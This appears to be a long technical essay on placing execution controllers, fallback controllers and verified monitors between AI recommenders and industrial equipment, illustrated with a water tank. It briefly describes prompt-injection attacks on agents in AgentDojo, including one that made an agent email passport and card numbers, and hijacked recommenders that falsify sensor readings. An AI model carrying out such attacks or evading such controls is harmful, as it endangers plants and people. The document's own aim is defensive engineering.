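A record that fails any gate gets no overall score, so a persuasive explanation can't make up for an overflow. ADMITBench reports the first failed gate and every other failure. For example, if the recommender proposed full flow at 3.80 m because of the false note, the record would fail first at T1, but correcting the evidence would not fix the failure at T4. Holding, checking a reading, and asking someone with more authority all count as valid actions. One test case, set in a distillation column, requires the model to refer the decision upwards because it lacks authority to act.

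Gate T4 can use a *rollout*, a simulation of what the plant would do after the action. The plant profile or the evaluation software fixes how far ahead the rollout runs, and the AI model can't shorten this period. At the tank, for example, a two-minute rollout at full flow from 3.80 m would end at 3.92 m and miss the overflow.

Misra and colleagues report no results for any language model, so ADMITBench by itself provides no evidence about how good industrial advice from these models is. They offer a method and two plant profiles, both from their own project. The first evidence on the gates in use comes from Vyas and Mercangöz, who also worked on ADMITBench. Their simulated plant makes acetone, and its 20 fault scenarios include failed pumps, leaks and lost cooling. Without an agent, 18 scenarios ended with the plant stopping. They then let GPT-5 nano propose corrective actions and compared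 five ways of checking them:

- With no check beyond format and range, the plant stopped in 9 scenarios.
- With a second call to the same model as judge, it stopped in 11.
- With a simulation that looked for the best recovery, it stopped in 5.
- With gates T0 to T3, it stopped in 5.
- With gates T0 to T4, it stopped in 6.

Each combination ran only once, so the difference between 5 and 6 means little. The judge also did badly with Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model. Stops rose from 13 without a check to 15 with the judge, but fell to 7 with deterministic gates. With GPT-5 nano and two other models on a different decision schedule, checked versions had 5 to 8 stops, so the choice of checker apparently mattered less there. The test favoured simulation because the simulator used for checking was an exact copy of the plant, and because the plant's clock stopped during checks, so a slow check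 had no effect on the plant.

ADMITBench evaluates records offline and doesn't stand between a model and a pump, so it is not a protection layer, as Misra and colleagues say. A pass means only that one record satisfied one plant profile, and a mistake in that profile can produce a misleading pass. ADMITBench doesn't replace hazard studies, formal control of plant changes, or the certification of safety systems. An engineer could reuse its gates inside an execution controller, as Vyas and Mercangöz did in simulation, but would still have to ensure that every command passes through the gates and that the gates use trustworthy measurements.

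### Fixed rules or a second model

Fixed rules cover only situations that someone has described in advance. Roy, Praharaj and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic-ZTA* that such rules are too rigid for networks where devices move, missions change and attackers find new methods. They built an access-control system in which language-model agents check identity, certificates and threats, among other things. If any of the three core agents refuses, the request fails. Otherwise, the system combines the agents' trust scores, weighted by their stated confidence, and compares the result with a threshold.

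On 160 synthetic requests, the agents allowed 3 of the 80 they should have refused (3.75 percent) and refused 5 of the 80 they should have allowed (6.25 percent). In the examples Roy and colleagues timed, a decision took between 46 and 134 seconds on a computer without a graphics processor. Their rule-based version made no errors on the same requests, and they timed one of its decisions at 0.7 milliseconds.

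Roy and colleagues still prefer agents because they need less manual rule-writing, explain their decisions, may recognise new threats, and can follow a changed policy without new code. These advantages matter for an organisation whose policies change weekly. But the test included no new threats, so it couldn't show whether recognising them would justify the agents' errors and delay. It also favoured the fixed rules, because the requests varied in the properties that the rules check, such as expired credentials and missing software updates. Neither version was tested on a situation that its policies didn't cover.

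Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested agents that handle airline bookings with tools that carry out any well-formed request, even one that company policy forbids. They added rules that check the booking database before each change. This raised the share of tasks that GPT-4o mini completed from 29.6 to 42.0 percent, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. In one task, a customer lied to obtain a cancellation. Agents with the rules handled it correctly in all 16 attempts, because the rule checked the booking record instead of relying on the customer's claim. Agents without the rules succeeded at most once in 16 attempts.

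The rules varied greatly in quality. All 161 refusals by the cancellation rule were correct, but 40 of the 42 refusals by the baggage rule blocked a change the agent should have made. A fixed rule repeats its mistake every time the same case comes up, though this also makes the mistake easier to find and correct. Reddy and colleagues' software also allowed a call whenever a rule crashed, to avoid needless refusals. An execution controller should refuse the call instead, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

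Missing or weak rules instead admit commands that should be refused. *NOMOS* (2026) turned written policies into fixed checks for software agents and tested them on AgentDojo. Most attacks failed, but one planted a calendar event because the rule was weaker than the policy clause behind it. Another made the agent email passport and card numbers to an address the user had mentioned, which the policy didn't forbid. *ToolGuardian* (2026) stresses that a deterministic policy may be incorrect or incomplete. It recommends mutation tests, in which engineers deliberately introduce an error into a rule to see whether their tests fail. If they change the tank's limit from 4.00 to 4.20 m and every test still passes, the tests are too weak.

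A second model could cover some of these gaps, but only if it fails on different inputs from the first. If the recommender and the checker each miss 5 percent of dangerous cases, both miss 0.25 percent when their errors are independent, but 5 percent when they always miss the same cases. Vyas and Mercangöz warn of such correlated errors when one model judges its own proposals. In Agentic-ZTA, all the agents run on the same Llama 3.1 model with different instructions and policies. Roy and colleagues argue that one compromised agent can block access but can't grant it. But a malicious sentence that misleads one agent might also mislead the others, and Roy and colleagues have not tested prompt injection.

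Fixed rules should decide, and a second model should be allowed only to add refusals or call a person. The model then can't turn a refusal into permission, so its errors can't cause an action that the rules forbid, though they can still interrupt useful work. If the error rate in Agentic-ZTA carried over to the tank, a model would wrongly refuse 18 of the 288 daily proposals, and during a 134-second check the level could rise by more than 13 cm. For routine flow commands, a model's check is not worth these errors and delays, because the forecast rule already covers the main hazard. For the yearly draining, a model could usefully search the maintenance notes for signs that a crew is in the valve chamber and warn the operator. ToolGuardian suggests a similar role for language models in interpreting policy, as long as the policy remains explicit and people can test and audit it.

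### Using a state that is true and current

Admission rules depend on accurate measurements, so the controller has to read the machine state from a source that the recommender can't write to, directly or through another program. Otherwise, the recommender could write a false level of 2.00 m and then propose full flow. *PLCBench* (2026), a study of what AI agents can do once they have access to a PLC, recommends checking writes against the state of the process. Where the consequences are serious, it advises against basing independent safety mechanisms on values that users can change through the same interface. The controller could read the tank level directly from the sensor's signal, though this wouldn't prevent an attacker from falsifying the sensor itself.

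Each sensor reading should include the time it was taken, and the controller should refuse commands when the latest reading is too old. The forecast can include a safety margin for the remaining delay.

Even a fresh reading can become wrong between the check and the action. Security engineers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* flaw. For example, an agent may inspect a configuration file and then load it after an attacker has replaced it. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) studied this flaw in language-model agents using 66 realistic tasks. It tested three measures: rewriting the agent's instructions, monitoring the state for changes, and fusing the check and the action into one tool. Automated detection was at most 25 percent accurate, and rewriting reduced the number of vulnerable plans by only 3 percent. The paper also reports a 95 percent reduction in the time available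 for an attack. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), the combined measures reduced the share of completed runs with such a flaw from 12 to 8 percent.

The execution controller can do better because it controls both steps. It should read the state, apply the rules and send the command without waiting in between. Any command that has waited needs a second check, just like one that an operator has approved.

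The controller also has to finish with one command before checking the next. Suppose the plant has installed its second pump, which delivers up to 90 m³/h, and both pumps share the daily limit of 2,400 m³. With 2,380 m³ already used, five minutes at full flow would bring the total to 2,395 m³ for the first pump alone and 2,387.5 m³ for the second alone. If the controller checked both commands against the same starting total, it would admit both, and the daily total would reach 2,402.5 m³.

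Some conditions can change after a command takes effect. A worker could open the tank's hatch one second after the pump speeds up, and no earlier check could have prevented that. The PLC therefore needs its own interlock that stops the pump when the hatch opens. For slow changes, *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends comparing the plant's behaviour with the forecast while the action is under way. If the forecast is for the level to rise by 5 cm in one minute and it rises by 8 cm, something is wrong with the pump, the sensor or the forecast, and the controller should respond without waiting for the next proposal.

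## Choosing what runs when a command is refused

The process keeps running after a command is refused. When the execution controller refuses a command for 180 m³/h at a level of 3.80 m, the pump continues at its previous flow and the level keeps rising. Something has to control the pump until the next acceptable command arrives, so the response to a refusal needs as much thought as the admission rules. The usual choices are to hold the last setting, move the equipment to a safe state, hand over to a person, or switch to a fallback controller.

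### Four responses and where they fail

Holding the last setting requires no extra equipment and suits a process that changes little before the next command, such as warehouse ventilation. It is wrong for a tank that is nearly full and still filling.

A safe state is a condition in which the equipment can remain indefinitely without doing harm. For a bench saw, the safe state is stopped. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, note that an autonomous car can pull over and a drone can fly to the nearest emergency landing place. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so they suggest that a group of them fly in non-intersecting circles until a person can intervene. Stopping the pump prevents an overflow but doesn't protect the town's supply. At 3.80 m the tank holds 190 m³, which lasts less than two hours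 if the town draws 100 m³/h.

Handing control to a person makes sense when the process is slow and the person already knows what is going on. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) allows a human to serve as the backup for an automatic function. Handover is wrong for a robot arm moving near people, or for the tank at 3.80 m and full flow, because either may do harm before a person reacts.

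A fallback controller keeps the process running, but it must be able to handle the state the process is in at takeover. If a reaction in a chemical reactor has begun to run away, for example, an ordinary temperature controller could open the cooling valve fully and still remove heat too slowly, so the plant needs an emergency shutdown instead.

For the tank, a fallback controller is the best of the four options, and it can be very simple. It starts the pump and brings it up to full flow when the level falls below 2.00 m, and stops the pump when the level rises above 3.00 m. In between, it leaves the flow unchanged, which is safe because it keeps measuring the level. The metre between the two levels holds 50 m³, so the motor starts less than once an hour even at the demand that makes it cycle fastest. This controller ignores electricity prices and demand forecasts, so pumping will cost more,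 but an engineer needs only an afternoon to work through everything it might do.

### Fail-closed and fail-safe

Security engineers call a gateway *fail-closed* if it blocks everything when it breaks or can't reach a decision. The "fail-safe defaults" that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended are fail-closed. Process engineers call equipment *fail-safe* if its failure leaves the process in a harmless condition. The two properties can conflict. A valve that supplies cooling water to a reactor should open when it loses power, because blocking the flow would let the reactor overheat.

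If an execution controller can't read the level or evaluate a rule, it should fail closed towards the recommender by refusing every proposal, and fail safe towards the pump by leaving it to a fallback controller that keeps the town supplied. The fallback controller should therefore run on the PLC, which can start it whenever the execution controller has been silent for too long. Lotto and colleagues likewise warn against assuming that the most restrictive response is inherently safer. They want designers to declare a fallback in advance, along with its assumptions, how long it remains valid and how the plant recovers from it.

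### Simplex

Control engineers developed runtime assurance long before language models existed. As Crenshaw (2008) recounts, Lui Sha's 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* described Simplex, an architecture that switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a program that sorts a list. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but can't verify a fast one. They allow the fast program to rearrange the items but not to add, delete or alter any. A short check then tests whether the list is in order. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the result is correct whatever the fast program does.

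A pump flow is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether 120 m³/h is the correct flow. Sha's solution is to check something else, namely whether the simple controller could still recover the process after the command. Applied to the tank, Simplex works like this:

1. The recommender proposes a flow.
2. A verified monitor calculates which levels the tank could reach before the next check if the pump ran at that flow.
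3. The monitor tests whether the fallback controller could prevent an overflow from every one of those levels.
4. If it could, the command goes ahead, even if it is a poor choice.
5. If it couldn't, the monitor switches to the fallback controller.

Mehmood and colleagues point out that checking only whether the next state is safe would be too late, because physical systems have inertia. A water level of 3.95 m is safe, but if the pump is running at full flow and takes 60 seconds to stop, the water can rise another 6 cm and overflow.

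Sha uses the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal flight controller is complex and performs well in a wide range of conditions. The secondary controller uses control laws originally developed for the 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary one can handle.

Sha lists three things engineers need to verify. Faults in the unverified component must not be able to corrupt the monitor or the simple controller, the simple controller must run on time, and it must work correctly despite every fault the designers assumed. The monitor also needs an accurate model of the process to identify which states are recoverable. If wear makes the pump take 90 seconds to stop, a proof based on 60 seconds no longer applies to the tank.

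Simplex is still part of current research. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes it as the layer that protects vehicles and drones during operation when they rely on large AI models. The paper is a research agenda and doesn't provide new evidence of how well this works.

### The tank's latest switching point

The tank is recoverable as long as the fallback controller can stop the pump before the water reaches 4.00 m. Suppose the execution controller accepts level readings up to 30 seconds old and checks the level every 10 seconds, and the pump takes 60 seconds to stop. In the worst case, nobody draws water and the pump delivers full flow throughout, so the level rises 1 mm/s.

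| | Readings up to 30 s old | Readings up to 600 s old |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the reading | 30 s | 600 s |
| Time between checks | 10 s | 10 s |
| Time for the pump to stop | 60 s | 60 s |
| Total delay | 100 s | 670 s |
| Possible rise at 1 mm/s | 0.10 m | 0.67 m |
| Latest switching point | 3.90 m | 3.33 m |

Each second of delay reduces the usable depth by 1 mm. A controller that relied on an archive updated every ten minutes would have to switch at 3.33 m, which would make 28.5 m³ of storage unusable.

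The calculation needs repeating whenever the equipment changes. If the plant installs the second inlet pump and both can run at full flow, the level can rise at 1.5 mm/s, and the switching point drops to 3.85 m. If the sensor can read 2 cm low, the switching point must drop another 2 cm.

The switching point is still necessary with the forecast rule. At 3.80 m the rule would allow 110 m³/h for five minutes, because the level would end at 3.98 m. If the controller then had to stop the pump, the water would rise almost 4 cm more and overflow. A monitor that switches at 3.90 m would act more than two minutes before the interval ends.

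The lower limit needs its own switching point, based on the town's highest plausible demand. If that demand exceeds 180 m³/h, no switching point is enough by itself, since the pump can't keep up even at full flow.

### The aviation practice

ASTM's practice, written mainly for drones, has separate names for the limit and the switching point. A *predefined bound* is a limit the aircraft must stay within, and a *trigger threshold* is the earlier point at which the monitor acts. For the tank, the bound is 4.00 m and the threshold is 3.90 m. Any violation of the bound counts as a failure of the protection system.

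The practice covers any "complex function", including machine learning, that hasn't gone through accepted aviation design assurance. An input manager checks incoming data for consistency, a safety monitor compares behaviour with the threshold, and a switch selects the complex function or a recovery function. A safety assessment sets the assurance level that these protective parts must meet. A recovery function can be "fail safe" or "fail functional", and the tank's fallback controller is fail functional because it keeps supplying water.

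ASTM counts a situation as covered only if the monitor can detect the problem and a recovery function can deal with it. Detecting a burst main doesn't protect the town if the leak exceeds the pump's capacity. The designer therefore has to work out which operating conditions the monitor and the recovery function each cover, and look for any that at least one of them can't handle.

ASTM claims that this architecture lets developers upgrade the complex function after certification with fewer changes to the approval. At the tank, the utility could similarly replace its AI model without repeating the whole overflow analysis, as long as the analysis never relied on the model's behaviour. The new version would still need approval and a new hash.

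The monitor may return control when the complex function behaves acceptably again. Lotto and colleagues are more cautious and treat each return as a new authorization, which may require fresh attestation, a minimum wait and a gradual restoration of permissions. In ADMITBench, Misra and colleagues allow a model's authority to shrink during a fault, but the model cannot gain authority by claiming to need more. Without a minimum wait, control of the tank could alternate between the recommender and the fallback controller every five minutes. The execution controller could wait to return control until the level is below 3.00 m and the recommender has made three acceptable proposals in a row.

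### Keeping a checked plan in reserve

Simplex requires engineers to verify the fallback controller in advance, which is difficult for equipment more complicated than a tank. Black-Box Simplex, which Mehmood and colleagues designed, avoids this verification by checking a specific plan at every step. A second controller adds commands after the proposed one that should bring the process to safety. A decision module simulates the whole sequence and accepts it only if the process stays within its limits, even if the last command repeats forever. The module then carries out the first command and stores the rest.

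Suppose the tank is at 3.50 m and the recommender proposes 120 m³/h. The plan is to run the pump at that flow for five minutes and then stop it. The level would rise to at most 3.70 m, then by up to another 4 cm while the pump stops, so the module accepts the plan. Five minutes later, at 3.70 m, the recommender proposes 180 m³/h. Any plan that starts this way could bring the level to 4.00 m before the pump begins to stop, so the module rejects it and carries out the next stored command, which stops the pump. It would do the same if checking the new plan took too long.

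Mehmood and colleagues prove that the process stays safe whatever the two controllers propose, provided that the decision module starts with a safe plan and never accepts an unsafe one. Because the module can replace a safe plan only with another safe plan, the safety of each step follows from the one before. A module that rejected every proposal would satisfy this theorem, so they also prove that the advanced controller keeps full control if its commands are always recoverable and the planning and checking are both optimal.

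In a simulation, neural networks steered a group of F-16 aircraft across a circle. The networks caused a collision when they controlled the aircraft directly. With Black-Box Simplex, 15 aircraft crossed the circle and stayed 1,500 feet apart.

The proof requires a model of the process that accurately predicts the outcome of every plan and allows for all disturbances. A plan that is safe forever can also be hard to find. In the tank example, stopping the pump prevents an overflow but eventually empties the tank, and any other fixed flow will overfill or empty it as demand changes. A complete plan would have to end with a controller that responds to the level, which Mehmood and colleagues mention as an option. For equipment this simple, the original Simplex is easier to use.

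### Shields

A reinforcement learning program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, so it may try dangerous actions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) guard against this with a *shield*, which they compute before the learning starts. The designer states the safety requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that involve time. For example, the water must stay above a minimum level, or a valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. The designer also supplies a simplified description of how the environment can respond.

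Software then treats safety as a game between the system and its environment. It finds every state from which the system can avoid a violation whatever the environment does, and the shield forbids only actions that could lead out of these states. For example, a car heading for a cliff has to brake while it still has room to stop.

A shield can act before the learner chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions. At the tank, the recommender could receive the highest flow allowed at the current level, which would reduce refusals. The execution controller would still have to check the proposal, because a hijacked model could ignore this limit. A shield can also act after the choice, by replacing an unsafe action with a safe one. The tank's controller could likewise replace any unsafe command that the parser has accepted, for example by reducing a proposed 180 m³/h to the highest safe flow.

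Alshiekh and colleagues don't need a complete model of the environment, but their simplified description must be conservative, meaning that it includes everything the real environment can do. If it leaves out the tank's second pump, the shield may allow a level from which nobody can prevent an overflow. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that the environments of language-model agents violate the assumption that a designer knows how actions affect safety. This is a serious objection to shielding an assistant that browses the web, but a much weaker one for the tank, where the level depends on the floor area and the flows in and out.

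### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* restricts commands gradually as the process approaches a limit, so the controller doesn't have to wait for a switching point and then stop the pump. The designer chooses a quantity *h* that is positive when the process is safe and zero at the limit. For the tank, *h* is the distance to the brim, 4.00 m minus the level.

*Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the standard definition. In every state, at least one available command must keep the rate of change of *h* at or above −α(*h*), where α is a continuous, increasing function that equals zero when *h* is zero. The closer the process is to the limit, the more slowly it may approach. A process that starts in the safe set stays there if every command meets this condition.

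In the simplest version, α is a constant that multiplies *h*. If nobody draws water, *h* shrinks at the rate of inflow divided by floor area, so the rule for the tank is:

inflow / area ≤ α × (4.00 m − level)

With α = 0.005 per second, the inflow allowed at 3.90 m is 50 m² × 0.005 per second × 0.10 m = 0.025 m³/s, or 90 m³/h. The limit is 180 m³/h at 3.80 m, 45 m³/h at 3.95 m and zero at the brim. If the pump follows the rule exactly, each halving of the distance to the brim takes at least 139 seconds, and the water never reaches the brim.

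A safety filter based on this rule carries out the permitted command closest to the proposed one. At the tank, that is the smaller of the proposed flow and the limit. With several actuators, the filter has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, which may have no solution. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, explain that this can happen when safety requirements conflict with actuator limits. For linear systems, they derive tests that show in advance where the filter will work. Such a conflict would arise if the tank were nearly empty while the town drew 240 m³/h, since no flow up to 180 m³/h could stop the level from falling.

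The simple rule also assumes that the controller has an exact reading of the current level and that the pump responds immediately. At 3.80 m the rule allows full flow, but this is safe only if the flow starts to fall as soon as the level rises. Holding full flow for the recommender's five-minute interval would raise the level to 4.10 m.

Even continuous adjustment can fail if it comes late. If the flow always follows the level from 100 seconds earlier (the total delay in the switching-point calculation) and the recommender always recommends the maximum, then by calculation the tank would overflow about 274 seconds after the level passes 3.80 m. A sensor that reads 5 cm low has a similar effect, because the rule then still allows 45 m³/h when the tank is completely full.

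The controller can allow for both the delay and the sensor error by using the highest level the tank could have reached instead of the measured level. The level can rise by at most 0.10 m in 100 seconds, so replacing 4.00 m with 3.90 m in the rule covers the delay. Subtracting the largest possible sensor error from 3.90 m covers the sensor error too. Without the sensor correction, the rule allows no inflow at a measured level of 3.90 m, which matches the switching point.

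Bensalem and colleagues warn that these guarantees weaken when assumptions about the environment fail during operation. The tank's rule assumes all the water comes from one pump. The monitor can partly check this, because a level that rises faster than 1 mm/s means water is coming from somewhere else or the sensor is wrong.

Filtering has another drawback when the recommender is faulty or hijacked. If the recommender keeps proposing 180 m³/h, the filter lets the level climb towards the limit and keeps it there, where the plant has the least margin for another fault. The fallback controller would stop the pump and let demand bring the level down. A filter therefore suits occasional corrections, but a long run of corrections should trigger the fallback controller.

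### When the suspect is a sensor

All these methods depend on measurements, so distrusting a sensor can be as disruptive as refusing a command. The usual zero-trust response to a suspicious device is to block it. Lotto and colleagues point out that this can remove readings that operators need. Their framework, Safety-Aware Zero Trust, controls three permissions separately:

- whether people can see the device's data
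- how far the data may influence automatic control
- whether the device may change the state of the equipment

If someone appears to have tampered with the tank's level sensor, the operator's screen can still show the sensor's reading with a warning, while the execution controller uses a second gauge. Revoking the sensor's permission to send commands wouldn't be enough, because a false reading could make a correctly working controller overfill the tank.

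The Telemetry Broker enforces the limits on data, and the Safety Engine chooses the response. The engine first discards any response that would break a hard physical limit, however much it would reduce the security risk. It ranks each remaining response by the security risk it would leave, the loss of performance, the physical harm that the restriction itself could cause, and the burden of switching to it.

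Lotto and colleagues tested the framework on a simulation of the IEEE 30-bus system, a standard power grid model, with 55 measurement streams and six controllable generators. The simulated attackers compromised measuring devices and sent false data designed to pass the grid's error checks.

| | No restrictions | Suspect devices isolated | Graduated restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of devices compromised | 9.0% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
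| Attacks that passed the checks and had a material effect | 69.9% | 5.0% | 6.1% |
| Share of data still visible | 100% | 98.1% | 98.6% |

Graduated restrictions prevented most of the harm from false data, but simple isolation prevented slightly more. Graduated restrictions gave only about half a percentage point more visibility, so the test shows that the trade-off exists but not that it is worthwhile.

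The generator tests showed that restrictions can themselves cause harm. In 8,000 decisions at each demand level, restricting the generators led to 15 violations of operating limits at the lowest demand, 18 at the middle level and 23 at the highest, which is fewer than 0.3 percent of decisions at any level. Passing on the same requests without restrictions caused none. The violations at the highest demand were surpluses of power, and each involved at least one generator that had rejected remote commands and held its previous output. Holding the last setting can therefore be unsuitable for a grid, just as it can for a filling tank.

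The Safety Engine's estimates of physical harm did little to prevent this. Its basic estimate changed no decisions. A version that also predicted the grid's behaviour over the next few seconds changed 92 of 8,000 decisions. These changes reduced the stress on the grid in 40 cases, increased it in 49 and made no difference in three.

Slow authorization also worsened control of grid frequency. When Lotto and colleagues increased the delays from 0.1 and 0.2 seconds to 0.4 and 0.6 seconds, the average peak deviation rose from 0.028 to 0.042 Hz and the average settling time from 0.08 to 0.23 seconds, even though the commands were the same. At the tank, an extra half-second would add only half a millimetre of water.

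Lotto and colleagues state that their findings "do not establish universal safety or consistent control-performance improvement". They tested one family of attacks on one simulated grid with simplified physics, and they say that other systems, such as water networks, need their own tests.

When the grid simulation ran out of trustworthy data, it could use its last valid estimate for one more step, but after a second failure it sent no new commands that depended on the estimate. The tank's execution controller could similarly stop accepting proposals once it had no trustworthy level reading. If the plant meters the water leaving the tank, the fallback controller could then match the inflow to the outflow. At 100 m³/h, a 5 percent metering error would change the level by 10 cm an hour, which would usually give an operator time to go to the tank and read the gauge.

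## Protecting the controller and adding an independent layer

The admission rules and the fallback controller protect the tank only if nobody can tamper with them. An attacker who takes over the execution controller can run the pump at 180 m³/h at any tank level, because the controller holds the credential for the PLC. Suppliers often call such devices "hardened", a claim that means little unless an inspector can test it.

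| Property | What an inspector can check at the tank |
|---|---|
| Small trusted computing base | There is a complete list of the hardware and software that a verdict depends on, with line counts |
| Separation from other software | The controller has its own computer, or a verified kernel isolates it |
| Robust parser | The parser uses a memory-safe language or comes with a proof of correctness |
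| Signed rules and software | The controller refuses a file after the inspector changes one byte |
| Separate accounts | No password or key from the model's environment works on the controller |
| Protected log | The inspector can't change or delete an entry from the model's host |

The list for the first row has to include parts that are easy to overlook, such as the level sensor's wiring, the code that talks to the PLC, and the clock. A controller whose clock is an hour slow would accept commands for up to an hour after they expire.

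Memory safety matters most in the parser, which handles whatever an attacker sends. In a language such as C, an overlong message can overwrite neighbouring data, possibly including the 4.00 m limit. A memory-safe language such as Rust normally prevents this, but it doesn't stop a programmer from writing a parser that accepts two flow values in one command.

A signature proves who approved a file but not that the file is current. Rules written before the plant installed its second pump still have a valid signature, so the controller should also refuse any version older than the one it is running. CISA recommends sending records of privileged sessions out of the OT network over a route that can't be used to control that network. Each log entry can also contain a hash of the previous one, which makes later changes detectable. The outside copy is still necessary, because someone could delete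 the most recent entries without breaking the chain.

### seL4 and its proofs

The operating system is usually the largest part of the trusted computing base. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines of code and says mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines. At that rate, a 2,000-line controller program would have two to six bugs, and 20 million lines of operating system beneath it would have at least 20,000. A stripped-down system would have far fewer, but still too many to find by inspection.

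A microkernel keeps only the essential functions in the privileged core of the operating system and runs everything else as separate, isolated programs. The seL4 microkernel has about 10,000 to 12,000 lines. In 2009 it became the first operating system kernel with a machine-checked proof that its code matches its specification. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* describes four main results, not all of which are available on every processor:

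- **Functional correctness.** The C code does exactly what the specification says and nothing more.
- **Binary correctness.** The machine code matches the C code, so a compiler bug can't invalidate the first result.
- **Security.** A program can't change data without permission, read it without permission, or interfere with another program's access to resources.
- **Initialisation.** The system starts with the access rights that its designer specified.

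The first proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof script for 8,500 lines of C, according to Heiser. The effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so doubling the specification could quadruple the work. A waterworks could reuse the finished kernel without repeating this work.

On seL4, the tank's controller could consist of four isolated programs: a network driver, the parser, the rule checker and the PLC connection. The kernel controls access through *capabilities*, unforgeable tokens that each grant access to one object. The driver can pass messages only to the parser, the parser can pass values only to the rule checker, and only the rule checker can reach the PLC connection. If a malformed message let an attacker take over the parser, the attacker could submit any flow, but the rule checker would still refuse 180 m³/h at 3.80 m.

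According to the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proofs take for granted that the hardware works as modelled, that about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors are correct, and that some 1,200 lines of startup code leave the kernel in a sound initial state. They don't cover information leaks through timing. Heiser adds that the verification applies only to a single processor core.

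The assumption about direct memory access (DMA) matters especially for the tank. Many network cards write incoming data straight into memory without going through the processor, and a misbehaving card could overwrite the kernel. An IOMMU, a hardware unit that restricts which memory a device can reach, can prevent this, but the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* states that no verified configuration takes one into account. The proof could therefore give the least assurance for the part of the controller most exposed to the recommender. A serial cable without DMA would avoid the problem and be fast enough, since the sample command, at about 100 characters, takes a tenth of a second to send at 9,600 bits per second.

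According to the seL4 Foundation, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code in more than 15 years of use. Small defects have turned up in every class of unverified code, including the startup code. *seL4 News* reports that the 17.0.0 release in 2026 fixed further problems outside the proofs, several of which Anthropic had reported. This pattern suggests the proofs work and inspectors should concentrate on the assumptions.

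Heiser also mentions a 2021 event at which hackers failed to take over a drone running seL4. Anderson's reasoning about tiger teams implies that their failure is only weak evidence that the system is secure, whereas seL4's proof also covers attacks that nobody tried.

seL4 is hard to use because it has no file system, networking or device drivers of its own, although newer systems built on it provide these. For a small waterworks, a separate computer running one short program may be the better choice. The kernel is more useful where several programs have to share a machine. In either case, isolation can't correct a wrong rule, so a controller with its limit set to 4.20 m would flood the cellar on a perfectly verified kernel.

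### Changing the rules

A rule change is the most powerful command in the system because it affects every command that follows, while a flow command lasts five minutes. If someone raised the forecast rule's limit from 4.00 to 4.20 m, the controller would allow full flow at 3.80 m, because the predicted level of 4.10 m would be below the new limit. Changing the tank's configured floor area from 50 to 100 m² would have the same effect, because the predicted level would fall to 3.95 m. Sensor calibration, the clock and the list of people who may sign rules need the same protection as the rules.

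CISA wants every change in OT, including updates to zero-trust policies, to go through a formal management-of-change process. A board reviews whether the change is technically sound, whether the equipment can physically support it, and how it affects safety, operations and maintenance. Management then authorises it, and engineers make a full backup immediately before and after the change.

A procedure on paper can't stop someone who has the right password, so the execution controller should enforce part of it. At the tank, a change could go through these steps:

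1. The engineer who wrote the rule, the engineer who checked it and the manager who approved it each sign the file with their own key. The controller refuses a file without all three signatures.
2. For two weeks, the controller evaluates the new rules without obeying them. It logs every proposal on which the old and new rules disagree, out of about 4,000.
3. Someone on site turns a key switch on the controller's cabinet and loads the new rules. CISA recommends multifactor authentication for changes to critical control logic and notes that physical access often serves as the second factor.
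4. The controller confirms that the new rules are running and keeps the old ones in case the plant has to return to them.

To return to earlier rules, the engineers should reissue them under a new version number, or the controller will reject them as outdated. They should restore only the rules, because restoring the earlier sequence number or daily pumping total could make an old command valid again, as with He and Yu's single-use grants.

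Requiring several signatures would be dangerous in an emergency. A single operator should be able to shut out the recommender or temporarily lower the flow limit, since the fallback controller keeps the town supplied. Raising the limit again should require the full process.

*State-Machine Governance of Adaptive Enforcement* (Agbedo and Qu, 2026) studies how an AI recommendation becomes an enforced security policy. Its system, ZTGuard, has three states: monitor, alert and enforce. The AI can recommend a move between them but can't carry it out. ZTGuard first checks who is asking, what evidence supports the move and whether the current state permits it. It then applies the policy, checks that all the devices have reached the new state, and returns to the previous state if any haven't.

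They compared this procedure with scripted operators in 36 simulated scenarios. Their measure, Control, averages four scores for traceability, accountability, complete records and reliable rollback. ZTGuard scored 0.972 and the scripted operators 0.720. Most of the gain came from better records, since the rollback score rose only from 0.917 to 0.972. The study can't show how much safer a plant would be, because the scoring rules differed between the two procedures, no real operators took part, and the recommendations were fixed inputs.

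Two failures are more useful to a builder than the average. In one, ZTGuard correctly refused an unauthenticated request but kept no record of it. The tank's controller should log refusals as carefully as approvals, because a series of refused rule changes may be the first sign of an attack. In the other, a slow device exceeded the 60-second limit for returning to its previous policy, taking 121 seconds. At full flow, the tank's level would rise 12 cm in that time. The fallback controller should therefore take over before a rollback starts and keep control until it finishes.

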